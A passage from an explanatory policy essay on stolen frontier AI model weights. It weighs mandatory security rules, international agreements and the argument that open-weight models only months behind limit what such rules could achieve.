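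A law could make one of those levels compulsory for unreleased models as well. This would put the duty on a company that regulators can find, and would take effect before the file had been copied to several countries. It would probably do more against criminals and careless insiders than against the intelligence agency. It would also cost developers money and slow their research, since staff would have less convenient access to the weights.

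### Agreements between governments

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, much as they do with nuclear material. Governments could agree to prosecute people who run stolen weights, remove copies from servers in their territory, and warn each other about thefts. Cybercrime treaties already help with extradition and evidence in hacking cases, but they do not deal specifically with weights.

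Such an agreement would make it harder for the fraud group and the chat company to find a safe country. It is also the only one of these changes aimed at the intelligence agency's government, but that government would have to give up a useful tool. Other countries could not easily verify that it had done so, because a copied file is much easier to hide than a nuclear facility. An agreement to cooperate against criminals therefore seems more realistic than an agreement not to spy.

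| Proposal | Who proposes it | Holders it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate whoever controls the weights | Logical option only | Recruitment firm and chat company; fraud group and uploader on paper |
| Offence of knowingly running or sharing stolen weights | Logical option only | Chat company, fraud group and uploader; recruitment firm once it knows |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Egan and Heim; Commerce Department in 2024 | Fraud group and chat company, if they rent chips |
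| Mandatory security | SB 1047; already in the AI Act for some models | None after a theft, but it could stop any of the five getting a copy |
| International agreement | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in general terms | Fraud group and chat company; intelligence agency only if its government complies |

### Open-weight models a few months behind

One argument against all of these proposals is that they could achieve little. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, according to Mondaq's comparison of American and Chinese models. If anyone can lawfully download a similar model within a year, a rule against running the stolen one would help for only a few months, but its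 drawbacks would be permanent.

This argument is convincing for the fraud group, because free models already write good scam messages and stealing a better one adds little. It is less convincing for capabilities that could do great damage before anyone is ready. If Model M can find serious flaws in widely used software, a six-month gap gives companies time to use similar models to find and fix those flaws first. The gap may also be larger for the most dangerous skills than the average across many tests, and open-weight developers could hold back models that have those skills.

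The published estimates also compare released models. Model M is unreleased, so its lead over the best open-weight model could be larger than those estimates. And a thief with lasting access to a developer's network could keep up by stealing each new model.

The January 2025 rule partly allowed for this problem. According to Mondaq's summary, it did not control weights less powerful than the best published ones, so a stolen model would have stopped being controlled once open-weight models caught up. The rule measured power by the number of operations used in training, which is a crude guide to danger. A new law could use tests of specific capabilities instead, so that restrictions on a stolen model would last only as long as it could do something dangerous that open-weight models could not.
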